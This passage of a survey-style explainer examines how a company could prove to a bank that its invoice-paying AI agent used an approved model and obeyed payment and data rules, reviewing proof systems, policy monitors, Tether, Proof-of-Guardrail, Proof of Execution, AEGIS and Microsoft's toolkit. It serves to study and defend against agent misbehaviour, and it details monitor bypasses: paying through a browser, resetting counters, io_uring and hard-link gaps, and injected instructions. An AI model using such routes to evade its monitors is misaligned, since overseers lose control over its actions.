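Both systems prove a version of the model that uses only integers, because otherwise an input can have more than one correct result. Production servers use floating point. In *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, Ticong reports that none of 192 replies from an ordinary floating-point server matched the integer model's top choice at every position. So an honest provider would fail a strict check unless it served the integer version.

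Converting a model to integers affects its quality. Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5 chose the same top token as the original at 86.3% of positions and predicted text somewhat less well. On school-level maths and general-knowledge tests, the integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored at most 1.7 percentage points below the originals. The invoice company would have to test its agent again on the integer model, because that is the version the proofs cover.

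A proof's coverage also depends on its settings. By default, FlashProve checks one token per request. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but each token only has to be plausible and need not be the model's top choice. Solberg notes that FlashProve also accepts a reply that has been cut short. If the model wrote "pay €4,800 once a manager approves", a provider could drop the last four words and still prove the rest. Sable checks every generated token, the random sampling and where the model stopped.

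Song tries to prove that ordinary floating-point inference was computed correctly. The provider's server runs as usual and records intermediate values, and a separate program later proves a random sample of the steps. Each step starts from the server's recorded inputs, so rounding errors don't build up from layer to layer. The tolerance for each step comes from published rounding rules for that operation. In tests on five models, honest computation passed all of the about 1.85 million checks on matrix multiplications.

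The sample size depends on how much cheating the customer will tolerate. If a share $\sigma$ of the computation is wrong, $k$ random checks all miss it with probability

$$(1-\sigma)^k$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $k = 105$, this is $2^{-105}$. Song needs such a small number because a provider could keep building new proofs until the random checks happened to fall on honest steps. Even after $2^{64}$ attempts, its chance of success would stay below $2^{-40}$.

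But with the default of $\sigma = 0.5$, a provider may skip almost half of the computation in every answer. Lowering the limit to 10% increases the work of proving to about 6.6 times as much. A provider can also skip some computation while staying within the rounding tolerance. On long texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, ignoring the least important earlier words could save up to 34–55% of the computation if the verifier saw only the outputs. Song's single-author preprint reports a complete proof for a model with just 0.6 billion parameters, and lists part of the zero-knowledge argument for that version as open. The proof took 450 seconds of GPU time.

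### Linking the result to a provenance record

| Method | What a pass supports | Cost | Who must cooperate | Link to a provenance record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on text | The answers resemble those of a reference model | A batch of API requests | Whoever supplies the reference | None |
| Activation fingerprints | The named model processed this text, within a tolerance | About one pass over the text | The provider and a verifier with the weights | Yes, if the verifier's copy matches the signed manifest |
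| Sampled recomputation | Most of the computation was correct | Part of a pass, plus commitments | The provider and a verifier with the weights | Yes, if the verifier's copy matches the signed manifest |
| Proof of the integer model | The committed model produced the checked tokens | About 50 to 94 times ordinary inference | The provider | Through the published root |
| Sampled proof of the floating-point model | Wrong computation stayed below a set share | 450 s of GPU time for a very small model | The provider | Through the published root |

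For an open model, the link can be quite strong because Sable's root is an ordinary hash that anyone can recompute. The bank's verifier could check the released weight files against the developer's signed manifest, run Solberg's conversion program on them and compare the resulting root with the one in the proof. The conversion is deterministic, so the verifier would avoid the uncertainty that Liu and Tsai found with most quantised copies.

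With a closed model, the bank has no files to convert, so the developer would have to sign the root and name the model it belongs to. Proofs would then show that the same committed model answered each request, and an outside evaluator could confirm that the model it tested is the one on sale. If the model card included the root, this would address Otsuka and colleagues' objection that nothing ties the card to the deployed model.

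The bank also needs the prompt to verify a proof, because each proof covers one answer to one request. The invoice agent's prompts contain suppliers' emails and possibly customer data, which the company's policy forbids it to send out.

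## Which policies can be checked from a record of actions?

A proof that the approved model wrote every answer does not show that the agent followed its rules, because those rules are about payments and emails. Checking them requires a trace, which is an ordered list of the agent's actions. Part of the invoice agent's trace might show it opening an invoice, looking up the supplier, paying €4,900, and then sending a confirmation. We assume for now that the trace is complete and genuine.

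A policy monitor checks each action the agent proposes against the record of actions so far, then allows or blocks it. An auditor can run the same check on the finished record, but too late to prevent a violation.

### What a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies which policies a monitor can enforce if it observes one run of a program and can only respond by stopping it. The monitor must evaluate each run on its own because it has no information about what the program would have done in other runs. It also has no information about later actions, so it must stop a run that already violates the policy, even if those actions might have corrected the violation. It must reject a bad run after a finite number of steps.

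Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties, which require that some "bad thing" never happens. If a run $\sigma$ violates a safety property $P$, the violation shows at a definite step $i$:

$$\neg P(\sigma) \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\;\forall \tau:\; \neg P(\sigma_{\le i}\,\tau)$$

Here $\sigma_{\le i}$ stands for the first $i$ actions and $\tau$ for any continuation. The invoice agent's limit of €5,000 per payment is a safety property because once a payment of €6,000 has gone out, nothing the agent does can undo the breach.

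No finite trace can show a violation of the policy "The agent must eventually pay every valid invoice", because the agent may still pay an outstanding invoice later. The policy is therefore not a safety property. If the policy set a 30-day deadline, an auditor could find violations by checking the trace for overdue invoices. But a monitor could not enforce the deadline by blocking actions, because it cannot stop time from passing. Schneider makes this point about a rule that limits how many seconds anyone may wait for a resource. Basin et al. (2012) therefore refined the theory by separating the actions a monitor can control from those it can only observe.

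### The payment limit as a state machine

A monitor that checks each payment separately would allow five payments of €4,900, although they total €24,500. To enforce the daily limit, the monitor must remember earlier payments. Schneider represents a monitor's memory as the state of what he calls a security automaton, a machine that reads one action at a time.

For the invoice agent, the state is the total $s$ of the payments allowed so far today. A trusted clock resets $s$ to zero at midnight. When the agent proposes to pay an amount $a$ to a recipient $r$, the machine applies this rule, where $R$ is the list of registered suppliers:

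$$\delta(s, \mathrm{pay}(r,a)) = \begin{cases} s + a & \text{if } r \in R,\ 0 < a \le 5000 \text{ and } s + a \le 20000 \\ \text{block} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the machine blocks a payment, $s$ stays the same. Without the condition $0 < a$, a "payment" of −€4,900 would allow another real payment.

| Payment | Total before | Total if allowed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st, €4,900 | €0 | €4,900 | Allow |
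| 2nd, €4,900 | €4,900 | €9,800 | Allow |
| 3rd, €4,900 | €9,800 | €14,700 | Allow |
| 4th, €4,900 | €14,700 | €19,600 | Allow |
| 5th, €4,900 | €19,600 | €24,500 | Block |

Schneider's monitor would shut the agent down at the fifth payment. A practical one can refuse the payment and let the agent carry on.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, studies a similar payments assistant with a daily cap for each recipient and proves that a monitor that decides before each action can enforce exactly those safety properties whose permitted histories its state machine can recognise, except for a policy that permits nothing. The proof assumes that the monitor's inputs are correct. If the agent could change the clock, it could reset its own total. The monitor also has to check every payment. A second copy of the agent with a separate monitor could spend another €20,000, so the company needs one running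 total for all its agents.

### Monitors that hold actions back

A monitor can enforce more policies if it can edit the agent's actions. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies monitors that can suppress an action and insert it later. Suppose the company requires an audit entry after every batch of payments. A batch without an entry breaks the rule, but adding the entry later fixes the violation, so this is not a safety property. An editing monitor can hold the payments back, report them to the agent as complete, and release them only after the agent writes the entry.

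Ligatti and colleagues show that this technique can enforce any reasonable "infinite renewal property", under which an endless run is valid exactly when it is valid at infinitely many points. This class includes every safety property and also covers transactions, which may be invalid partway through but valid at the end.

The technique fails when the agent needs a real reply from outside. As Ligatti and colleagues point out, a monitor can't simulate sending an email, wait for the answer, and then decide whether the agent should have sent it. Payments raise a similar problem because the agent can't take them back. Ray's example is the rule that a confirmation must follow every payment. If the monitor has to decide at once, it can allow the payment and risk that the confirmation never comes, or refuse it and possibly block an agent that would have complied.

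The company can often avoid this by requiring the audit entry before the payment. This rule is a safety property, which an ordinary monitor can enforce. *VIGIL* (2026) describes a monitor for such rules, which allow an agent to take an action only after a specified check. The monitor checks the whole trace so far and turns each decision into a logic problem for an automated solver.

### Why data leaks are harder to detect

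The rule that no customer data may leave the company is harder to check than the payment limit, because information can leave without a copy of the file. If the agent attaches the customer list to an email, the trace shows it. But suppose the agent tells a supplier that the company will need fewer parts in May. It may have taken this from a published sales forecast or inferred it from a customer's cancelled order, and the email is the same in both cases. The trace may show that the agent opened the customer's file, but not whether the file influenced the email. To find out, someone would have to know what the agent would have written if the customer had not cancelled.

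The rule therefore compares several possible runs. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, gave such policies their formal theory. A run can pass or fail an ordinary property on its own, whereas a hyperproperty is a condition on the whole set $T$ of runs that a system can produce. A simplified version of the leak rule is

$$\forall t, t' \in T:\ \mathrm{pub}(t) = \mathrm{pub}(t') \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{out}(t) = \mathrm{out}(t')$$

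where $\mathrm{pub}$ stands for all the inputs except customer data and $\mathrm{out}$ for everything that leaves the company. Two runs that differ only in their customer data must send out the same messages. Language models usually choose words partly at random, so a realistic version would have to compare the probabilities of messages.

Blocking actions can even cause a leak. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that unpredictably outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit. Its possible outputs do not depend on the secret, as the policy requires. Removing runs can never break a safety property, but removing some of this program's runs so that it always outputs the secret bit breaks the policy. Similarly, if a monitor withheld the invoice agent's emails only after a customer cancelled, a supplier could infer the cancellation from the missing emails.

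Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, surveys methods for specifying and checking such policies. For instance, an evaluator could run a test copy of the agent twice with different customer data and compare the emails. This can reveal a leak, but a few pairs of runs can't rule one out. A monitor on the live agent can't make this comparison because it has only one run. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) applies the same limit to the monitors in current agent systems and concludes that they cannot enforce rules about the purpose for which an agent uses data.

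In practice, developers enforce a stricter safety property that rules out the leak along with some harmless behaviour. The simplest one forbids all sending once the agent has read a protected file. After opening the customer list, the invoice agent could not send any more payment confirmations, even ones without customer data. Labels allow a monitor to be more selective.

### How Tether tracks labels

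Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, describe a monitor of this kind from Google DeepMind, published in November. They built it for agents that run commands in a computer's terminal, such as coding agents. Its labels have two parts. Confidentiality ranges from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret, and integrity is either Trusted or Untrusted. The labels form a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a join, written $\sqcup$. The join is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. For example:

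$$(\text{Secret}, \text{Trusted}) \sqcup (\text{Public}, \text{Untrusted}) = (\text{Secret}, \text{Untrusted})$$

Tether stores a label $\sigma(r)$ for the contents of each file or network address $r$, and a label $\mathcal{T}$ for everything the agent has seen so far. It describes the agent's behaviour with 11 abstract actions, most of which update the labels:

| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| Read file $r$ | $\mathcal{T}$ becomes $\mathcal{T} \sqcup \sigma(r)$ |
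| Write to file $r$ | $\sigma(r)$ becomes $\sigma(r) \sqcup \mathcal{T}$ |
| Copy file $a$ to $b$ | $\sigma(b)$ becomes $\sigma(a)$, joined with the label of $b$'s folder |
| Upload file $a$ | No change, but the policy can check $\sigma(a)$ and $\mathcal{T}$ first |

In the paper's example, an agent uploads a harmless status report to an outside website, overwrites the report with a sensitive list of servers, and runs the same upload command again. A policy rule allows uploads only if the file's label is Public. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because overwriting the file changed its label to Sensitive.

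A label attached to data follows it through any number of copies. A monitor that keeps only a log of past actions needs a separate pattern for each possible chain of copies. With $m$ ways to copy a file, there are $m^j$ chains of $j$ copies. For example, five ways to copy a file give 625 chains of four copies.

The text of a command often doesn't reveal what it will do, since a single line can start a long program. Tether therefore first runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system. It records the program's requests to the operating system and holds outgoing network requests in a proxy. It then infers the abstract actions from these events and checks them against the policy. If the policy allows them, Tether makes the file changes permanent and forwards the network requests; otherwise it discards both.

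Tether is deliberately cautious when it infers where data came from. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as derived from the first, even if the program used nothing from the first file.

### What the proofs cover

Tether's policy language is part of Lean 4, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Sistla and colleagues proved general facts about the language, including that adding a permissive rule can never override a denial and that the order of the rules doesn't matter. They also proved seven guarantees for the 24-rule policy in their experiments, all of which hold for traces of any length. One is that if the agent starts without Secret data, such data never enters the text it works from. A language model helped write the proofs, which is acceptable because Lean rejects faulty ones.

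Sistla and colleagues tested Tether by replaying recorded agent runs from two benchmarks for system administration and software engineering. Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope, but also 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). In 50 of these 74, the agent had tried to edit a protected file without being asked to. Another 17 involved reading secret files, for instance when a search command opened every file on the disk. Claude Code's Auto Mode, which uses a language model to judge commands, caught 91.6% of the same attacks.

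The perfect score applies only to runs in which Tether could trace and interpret every action. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other require someone to judge the content, for example to notice malicious code in a file the agent is allowed to edit. In many other runs, Tether can only block or flag an action, because it does not model what happens inside databases or background programs. The researchers also refined the policy using runs from the benchmarks, so a company with new tasks may see a false alarm rate above 4.7%.

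The proofs start from the abstract actions and assume that these were inferred correctly from system events. In an early version, this inference had gaps. When the researchers had an AI agent attack that version, 40% of its attempts succeeded, partly because Tether overlooked hard links, which give one file a second name. After three rounds of repairs, no attempts succeeded on the ten test tasks. The proofs also don't cover the operating system's kernel, the tracing software, the network proxy or the choice of starting labels. In the experiments, any file without its own label counted as Public, so if someone had forgotten to label an export of the customer list, sending it out would have been allowed.

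The proofs also do not establish the full leak rule, because Tether monitors one run at a time. A monitor like Tether would still stop the agent from attaching the customer list to a payment confirmation on the invoice's instructions, whatever made the agent obey. But if the agent has to read the list to match an order, $\mathcal{T}$ becomes Secret and the monitor blocks every later email. The company would then need a "declassify" action, perhaps for confirmations that contain only an invoice number and an amount. Sistla and colleagues left out this action because their policy did not need it. They also left counting to future work, so Tether as published could not enforce the €20,000 daily limit.

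### Rules that need judgement

Suppose the company adds a rule that the agent must not give suppliers misleading advice. A state machine could enforce the rule if its input identified the misleading emails, but no digest, label or running total can identify them. A person or a model has to read each email. Ray likewise treats whether an email contains personal data as a fact that only a fallible judge can supply.

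Once such a judge is making the best use of the information it has, it can miss fewer violations only by blocking more harmless emails. The company can test the judge on labelled examples and choose a threshold that keeps misses below a stated rate, but Ray shows that this guarantee may require blocking everything. The guarantee also depends on future violations resembling the test examples, and an attacker can reword a message so that it doesn't. Blocking also changes what the agent tries next, so results from recorded emails may not carry over to a live agent.

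Signed evidence can show the bank that a particular judge model read the email and classified it as not misleading, but not that the classification was correct.

Sometimes the company can replace part of the judgement with facts from other sources. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) proposes that an agent collect signed statements from independent sources before each high-risk action. Each statement includes an identifier for that action and an expiry time, and a fixed policy checks the full set. The registered supplier's fraudulent invoice breaks none of the agent's three rules, but it might fail this check if the warehouse had to sign that the goods arrived. The method shows only that the warehouse signed the statement, which could still be false. Salfeld-Nebgen also concedes that the method would not stop an agent that splits a harmful plan into legitimate steps.

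### Errors in translating written policies

People write policies in ordinary language, and someone has to turn them into formal rules. Even "€20,000 per day" is ambiguous. The state machine above resets at midnight, so the agent could pay €19,600 just before midnight and the same amount just after. If the company meant any 24-hour period, these payments together exceed the limit, but the state machine allows both.

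Schneider pointed out in 2000 that a rule against sending messages works only if the formal definition of "send" covers every way to send one, including any buried deep in the system.

Developers now often use a language model to translate policy text into formal rules. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) reports that existing systems typically do so without validating the result. Ideally, the text and the rules would give the same decision in every situation, but nobody can check this directly while the text is ambiguous. A translated rule can therefore load without errors and still forbid the wrong action. Asking a language model to check the rules does not guarantee that they are right. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes verification assisted by such models as accessible and scalable but without formal soundness.

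One way to find such errors is to translate each formal rule back into plain language and compare it with the original sentence. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) tested this on 120 rules with deliberate errors. Each rule gave broader access than its sentence did, such as to a whole patient record instead of one field. The check found 109 of the errors (90.8%) and wrongly flagged 2.3% of 610 correct rules. In a test with more kinds of error, one judge model found 85.1% and another 94.6%, and together they missed only four errors. A model's real mistakes may be harder to spot than these made-up ones.

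Comparing rules with sentences one at a time can also miss a sentence that has no rule. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) therefore adds a coverage check to confirm that each requirement has at least one rule. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) describes another translation system and states that human oversight is still essential in high-stakes cases.

A faithful translation of a written policy reproduces any mistakes in it. *PolicyBank* (2026) distinguishes the policy an organisation has specified from the one it actually requires, and some actions may comply with one but not the other. The invoice company may have written "registered suppliers" when it meant suppliers that someone had checked in the past year.

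For the bank, the digest of a policy file identifies the formal rules, but the company's promise was in words. Someone at the bank could read the formal version of three short rules. If the policy is like the one in the Tether experiments, which combines 24 rules with long lists of files and exceptions, reviewing the guarantees that Lean has checked may be easier than reading the rules. The bank would still have to decide whether those are the guarantees it needs.

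## How can an operator prove that a policy was applied?

A state machine can enforce the invoice agent's payment limits only if the monitor detects every payment. The bank can't assume it does, because the invoice company runs the monitor and keeps the records. The bank needs evidence that the monitor was running the agreed rules and approved the payment the bank is about to make. It also needs some assurance that the agent could not bypass the monitor.

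Security engineers call this last requirement, that every action must pass through the monitor, complete mediation. *Proof of Execution* links its version of the rule to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder on protecting information in computers. An operating system can come close to complete mediation because programs normally need its kernel to reach the disk or the network. Agents often have no single point that all their actions must pass through. When Microsoft (2026) announced its Agent Governance Toolkit, it compared agents to untrusted programs that share resources "with limited mediation of their actions". In a post about an extension to the toolkit, Microsoft describes agent security as scattered across system prompts, application code, content classifiers and policy engines.

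Suppose the invoice agent also has a web browser with the company's online-banking password saved in it. The monitor refuses a fifth payment of €4,900 through the payment tool and signs a record of the refusal. The agent then makes the same payment in the browser. The signed record is accurate, but the agent has exceeded the daily limit.

### Proving that a guardrail ran

Jin and colleagues designed Proof-of-Guardrail for cases where a developer advertises a guardrail but skips it or runs an altered version. A guardrail is a filter that judges whether an agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls are acceptable. Because the developer may have good reasons to keep the rest of the agent secret, the system separates the guardrail from the agent. A public wrapper program contains the guardrail and its settings, and the TEE measures this program when it starts. The wrapper then loads the private agent,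 which the measurement does not cover, and passes the agent's messages through the guardrail.

For a request $x$ and a response $r$, the wrapper computes

$$d = H(x, r)$$

and the TEE signs $d$ together with the wrapper's measurement. The user computes the expected measurement from the public source code and compares it with the signed one. The user also hashes the request and response to check $d$. The tests used Nitro Enclaves, a TEE from Amazon Web Services (AWS), so the signature comes from Amazon's platform and the user has to trust Amazon to measure the code correctly.

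To test the checks, Jin and colleagues changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the signed document in 100, and the response in another 100. Verification failed every time, as it should if the hashes and signatures work. These trials did not test whether an attacker could exploit a flaw in the unaltered wrapper.

The TEE made the system slower and more expensive. In one test, the average time to generate a response rose from 2.05 to 2.83 seconds. Jin and colleagues put the average added latency at 34%, although the plain mean of their four measurements is 30%. The server cost 18.5 times as much as an ordinary one, one of Amazon's smallest, because the enclave has to keep a whole Linux system in memory, but the difference is only about $130 a month.

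A more serious problem is the guardrail's accuracy. On a set of chatbot conversations, the guardrail model Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe content, and 59% of its warnings were correct, for a combined F1 score of 0.56 out of 1. A response can therefore have a valid proof even if the guardrail missed something harmful. A dishonest developer can also study the public guardrail and practise getting around it. For these reasons, Jin and colleagues warn against presenting the proof as proof of safety.

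Llama Guard 3 and the agent's model, GPT-5.1, both ran outside the enclave. The wrapper called Llama Guard through OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many providers. The enclave's measurement covers the code that sends text to Llama Guard and acts on the answer, but not the weights of either model. If the provider replaced Llama Guard with a cheaper model, the measurement would stay the same. The company could address this by running the guardrail model in a confidential virtual machine with a suitable GPU.

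The demonstration on the messaging service Telegram has a further weakness because the agent itself requests the attestation and writes the text to be signed. In the printed example, the signed text begins "No. Do not put the whole", while the answer shown to the user begins "No. You should not put the entire $20,000". If the example is accurate, a user who hashed the visible answer would get a hash that doesn't match the attestation. This version also leaves the user's question out of the digest, so someone could present a genuine answer as the reply to a different question.

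The invoice company could put its payment rules in the wrapper instead of a guardrail model. The bank could read those few lines of code, and the result would not depend on a model's judgement. But the wrapper also has to track how much the agent has paid that day. An AWS enclave has no permanent storage, so if the company restarted it after the fourth payment, the total would return to zero while the measurement stayed the same. The wrapper would need to get the total from a source the company can't reset, such as the bank.

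### Linking each effect to an approval

A signed response shows what the agent wrote, but not what the payment tool did afterwards. *Proof of Execution* describes a system that also records effects. It divides the work between four components. For an invoice, they would operate as follows:

1. The planner, which is the agent, proposes a payment.
2. The gateway checks the proposal against the rules and signs a decision to allow or deny it.
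3. The effector makes the payment. It is the only component with credentials to do so.
4. The recorder signs each event and includes the previous event's digest, which links the events in order.

The design represents an execution as three objects, $(C, T, R)$. The contract $C$ specifies whom the agent acts for, what it may do, which policy applies and for how long. The trace $T$ contains the signed events. The replay context $R$ holds what someone would need to repeat the run, including model and tool versions, random seeds and captured inputs such as the invoice text.

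A validator then checks that the run began with an approval under a valid contract, that every effect refers to an earlier approval covering it, and that no effect follows from a denied request. It also checks the links between events and compares the replay context with the digests in the trace. If every check passes, the system issues a certificate that contains digests of all three objects and is signed with the gateway's key.

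This binds the payment to its approval more firmly than an ordinary log does, because the company can't delete a payment from the middle of the trace or move an approval without breaking a link. But the published check compares only the type of action with the scope of the approval. If the approved scope were "pay suppliers", a payment of €49,000 could pass. The certificate would cover the €5,000 limit only if the company wrote the amount into the permission.

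*Proof of Execution* gives an upper bound on an attacker's chance of obtaining a valid certificate for a run that broke the guarantees:

$$\Pr[\text{success}] \le \mathrm{negl} + \epsilon_{\mathrm{tc}} + \epsilon_{\mathrm{dep}} + \epsilon_{\mathrm{clock}}$$

The term $\mathrm{negl}$ is the negligible chance of forging a signature or finding two inputs with the same digest. The other three terms are the chances that an effect goes unrecorded, that the run uses an undeclared input, and that the recorder's clock runs backwards. These three depend on how well the company manages its systems, not on cryptography, and the paper does not estimate them.

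The bound also assumes that nobody has misused the gateway's or recorder's key. If the invoice company holds both keys, it can invent a compliant history and sign it. To guard against this, an outside party could hold the keys, or the company could run the gateway and recorder in a TEE.

The prototype ran on a single computer and added about 2.7 milliseconds per execution. That made a very short task 66% slower and a batch of 50 parallel tasks 4% slower, but it would hardly matter when a language model takes seconds to answer. The validator rejected every trace in 10,000 trials where effects had skipped the gateway, and in another 10,000 where events had been altered, reordered or deleted. It rejected none of the unmodified traces. However, the effects that skipped the gateway still appeared in the trace, where the validator could detect that they had no approval, whereas a payment made in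 the agent's browser would not appear there.

The replay guarantee is also limited for agents, because it requires the same inputs to produce the same result each time, and language models do not reliably do this across different hardware. An auditor could instead replay the run using the model's stored answers, which would test whether the record is consistent but not whether the named model wrote those answers. The bank would also need the captured inputs, which may contain customer data. A version that uses a zero-knowledge proof to keep the trace hidden is still future work.

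### Facts from outside the company

A company that runs both the gateway and the recorder is signing statements about its own system. Salfeld-Nebgen's model gives outside institutions a larger role. The agent has no authority to carry out designated high-risk actions. It first declares the proposed action to a governance hub, which returns a random identifier and a list of required facts. The agent then asks the institutions responsible for those facts to confirm them.

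For a payment, a carrier might sign a statement that it delivered the goods. The agent can't forge the signature, and it can't reuse the statement for another payment because the identifier would not match. If the statements satisfy the hub's policy, the hub makes the payment or gives the agent a token limited to that action.

The hub's log contains the original statements, so the bank could repeat the decision without relying on the hub's conclusion. The hub also signs a receipt when it completes an action, and a later action can require this receipt. For example, the company could allow a payment confirmation only after the hub has signed a receipt for the payment.

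In one of Salfeld-Nebgen's examples, an agent tries to release new software. Separate services must confirm that the tests passed and covered at least 80% of the code, that two reviewers approved it, and that a scan found no serious vulnerabilities. The testing service's sample statement includes the identifier and the test results, but not the version tested. Unless the service gets the version from a trusted source, an agent could have one version tested and release another. The carrier's statement should likewise include the invoice number and the amount of goods delivered.

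The bank could act as one of these institutions and sign the total paid so far that day, so that a monitor would not lose count after a restart. But if the total is €14,700 and the agent requests two payments of €4,900 at the same moment, the bank could issue a valid statement of that total for both. Each payment would pass on its own, but together they would bring the total to €24,500. Salfeld-Nebgen notes that facts can change between the check and the action, and uses expiry times to limit the gap. Here, the hub would also have to process payments one at a time.

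The design has proof-of-concept code but no measurements of its speed or resistance to attack. Its main advantage is that the invoice company would need another organisation's help to fake the evidence. That advantage disappears if the company owns the warehouse that confirms the deliveries. The hub governs only the actions on the company's list, so if the company lists payments but not emails, the agent can email the customer list to outsiders without approval.

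### Watching the agent from the operating system

The designs above depend on the agent sending its actions through a wrapper, gateway or hub. AEGIS, a system by Li and colleagues for shared computing clusters, instead monitors operating-system calls. It uses a Linux facility called eBPF to run small programs in the kernel that detect when a program opens, reads or writes a file, makes a network connection, sends data or starts another program.

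Every second, a collector on each machine signs a record listing the files accessed, the amounts of data transferred and a hash of the agent's process state. It sends the record to a central verifier, which can respond to a violation by slowing the job, revoking its file access, or suspending or ending it. The verifier also compares agents with one another, because one hijacked agent may leave data in a shared folder for another to send out.

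Li and colleagues tested this kind of coordinated attack and three others, in which the agent found hidden instructions in a shared data file, in a temporary folder used by several people's jobs, or in the output of a compromised tool. AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials, after a median of about 500 milliseconds.

The detection time mostly reflects the test design. The researchers started each attack halfway through a one-second reporting period, so a report was due half a second later. When they lengthened the period to ten seconds, detection took five seconds. In the one-second tests, a median of 50 to 519 bytes was sent out before detection, and 50 bytes is enough for a customer's name and account number. AEGIS can limit a long theft of data, but a payment needs only one request and would probably be complete before the report arrived.

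In a controlled test of 42 harmless actions from six workflows, AEGIS raised no alerts. The result is encouraging, but the sample is small. If AEGIS wrongly flagged 7% of harmless actions, it would still have about a one in 20 chance of raising no alerts in a test of this size.

In another controlled test, the researchers removed AEGIS's data limits, its check for sensitive files, its comparison of agents and its list of injection patterns, one at a time. Each removal let exactly one of the four attacks through. With only basic rules about file paths left, AEGIS detected none. Every component was therefore useful, but the test contained one attack for each component, and a fifth kind of attack might get past all of them.

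Operating-system calls cover many actions that a list of tool calls would miss, but they reveal less about what an action means. When the invoice agent pays a supplier, AEGIS can detect an encrypted connection to the bank and the amount of data sent. It cannot detect the recipient or the sum, so it cannot enforce the €5,000 limit. It is better suited to the rule about customer data, but it still cannot read the encrypted messages the agent sends to its language model. An attacker could hide a few customer records in those messages without exceeding the data limit.

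The signed bundles would also not convince a bank that distrusts the invoice company. Li and colleagues assume that the kernel, the collector and the job scheduler are trustworthy, which makes sense for a computing centre that wants to detect hijacked agents on its own machines. But the invoice company controls all three, so it could modify the collector to leave out a file access and sign the rest. A TEE that measures the kernel and the collector would make this harder.

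### Installed controls and working controls

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is open-source software that companies can add to existing agents to check proposed actions against a policy and keep an audit log. Microsoft's *Tutorial 18 — Compliance Verification & Attestation* describes two ways to produce evidence that an agent is under the toolkit's control, and the two support very different claims.

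The basic mode checks for ten software components, one for each risk on an OWASP list. It tries to load each module and looks for the expected component inside. If it finds all ten, it reports a score of 100% and a grade of A. The check does not need a running agent or a policy, so the invoice company could get this result by installing the toolkit on a spare laptop and running the command.

The evidence mode reads a file produced by a live deployment. The file lists the loaded policy files, registered tools, software versions and audit log destination. It also records whether the policy contains rules that deny actions or denies everything by default. With the strict option, verification fails if this evidence is missing or weak. This check could reveal that the company installed the toolkit but forgot to load the payment policy. However, the file describes the agent's configuration, not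 its payments, and the company's own software writes it.

The difference between the modes matters because several configuration errors leave the toolkit installed but ineffective. According to Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, the toolkit allows every action if nobody has loaded a policy, and its dashboard may still show the agent as "governed". Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* adds that a tool registered under an unexpected name can escape rules that use its usual name. In another post, Microsoft gives the example of a typo in a policy file that silently disables every deny rule. The basic mode would give a perfect score in each case. A policy that denies any action it does not explicitly allow would prevent most of these failures.

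The tutorial calls the resulting record "signed", but the sample record contains a SHA-256 digest and no signature. Anyone who changes the record can compute a new digest. The bank would detect the change only if it had already received the original digest or could get it from somewhere the company doesn't control.

The audit log has similar gaps. Microsoft's draft *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification* requires that logging never delay a decision. Events wait in a queue that holds 1,024 by default, and when the queue is full, the software discards the oldest event and counts the loss. This keeps an agent running when the logging system is slow, but a burst of harmless requests could push the record of an important one out of the queue before the software exports it. *Proof of Execution* instead requires the effector to wait for the recorder's signed acknowledgement before acting.

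The draft also links log entries by their digests, but these digests do not cover every field. Someone could change the recorded policy version or the name of the person who approved an action without breaking the chain. The list of covered fields also omits the policy decision. Microsoft plans to cover the policy version and the approver in the next version of the specification.

Microsoft's *AGT Conformance* sets a stricter standard on paper. It requires software to intercept every tool call before execution, with no way around the check. Developers run the published tests themselves and submit a link to the results. These tests can show that the toolkit intercepts the calls it receives, but not that a particular company has closed every other route. Only the highest level requires a signing key held in hardware, and Microsoft suggests combining that level with a TRACE record for outsiders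 who don't trust the operator.

### Actions that never reach the monitor

None of these systems can establish complete mediation by signing the monitor's decisions, because an action that avoids the monitor produces no decision to sign. Each one relies on a further condition that closes the other routes:

| Design | What is signed | Who signs | What complete mediation requires |
|---|---|---|---|
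| Proof-of-Guardrail, Jin and colleagues | The wrapper's measurement and a digest of the response, usually with the request | Amazon's TEE platform | The private agent can act only through the wrapper |
| *Proof of Execution* | Decisions, events and a final certificate | The gateway and the recorder | Only the effector has working credentials |
| Institutional attestation, Salfeld-Nebgen | Facts tied to one request, and a receipt for the action | Outside institutions and the hub | The list includes every risky action, and the agent can't perform these itself |
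| AEGIS, Li and colleagues | File, network and program activity, once a second | A collector on each machine | The monitored calls cover every route, and the kernel reports them correctly |
| Agent Governance Toolkit, Microsoft | Audit records, at the two higher conformance levels | The operator's software | Every tool call goes through the toolkit |

A TEE can attest part of this condition. In Jin and colleagues' system, the measured startup program isolates the enclave from the network and lets the agent reach a language model only through the wrapper's proxy. A reader of the code can check this. But the private agent is loaded later, and if it can run commands inside the enclave, it may be able to disable the guardrail. The researchers suggest limiting the private part to prompts and other files that cannot execute. Even then, the measurement applies only to that enclave, and the company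 could run a second agent elsewhere with its own access to the bank.

AEGIS monitors more routes on each machine, but its six monitoring points do not cover every way Linux can move data. For example, the io_uring interface lets a program queue file and network operations without making the usual system call for each one. Li and colleagues do not report testing this route.

The toolkit has the weakest separation. Microsoft describes it as middleware in the application, without operating-system or hardware isolation. If the agent can write and run its own program, that program may be able to contact the bank directly instead of calling the registered payment tool. Microsoft recommends adding containers and network restrictions to catch attempts to escape.

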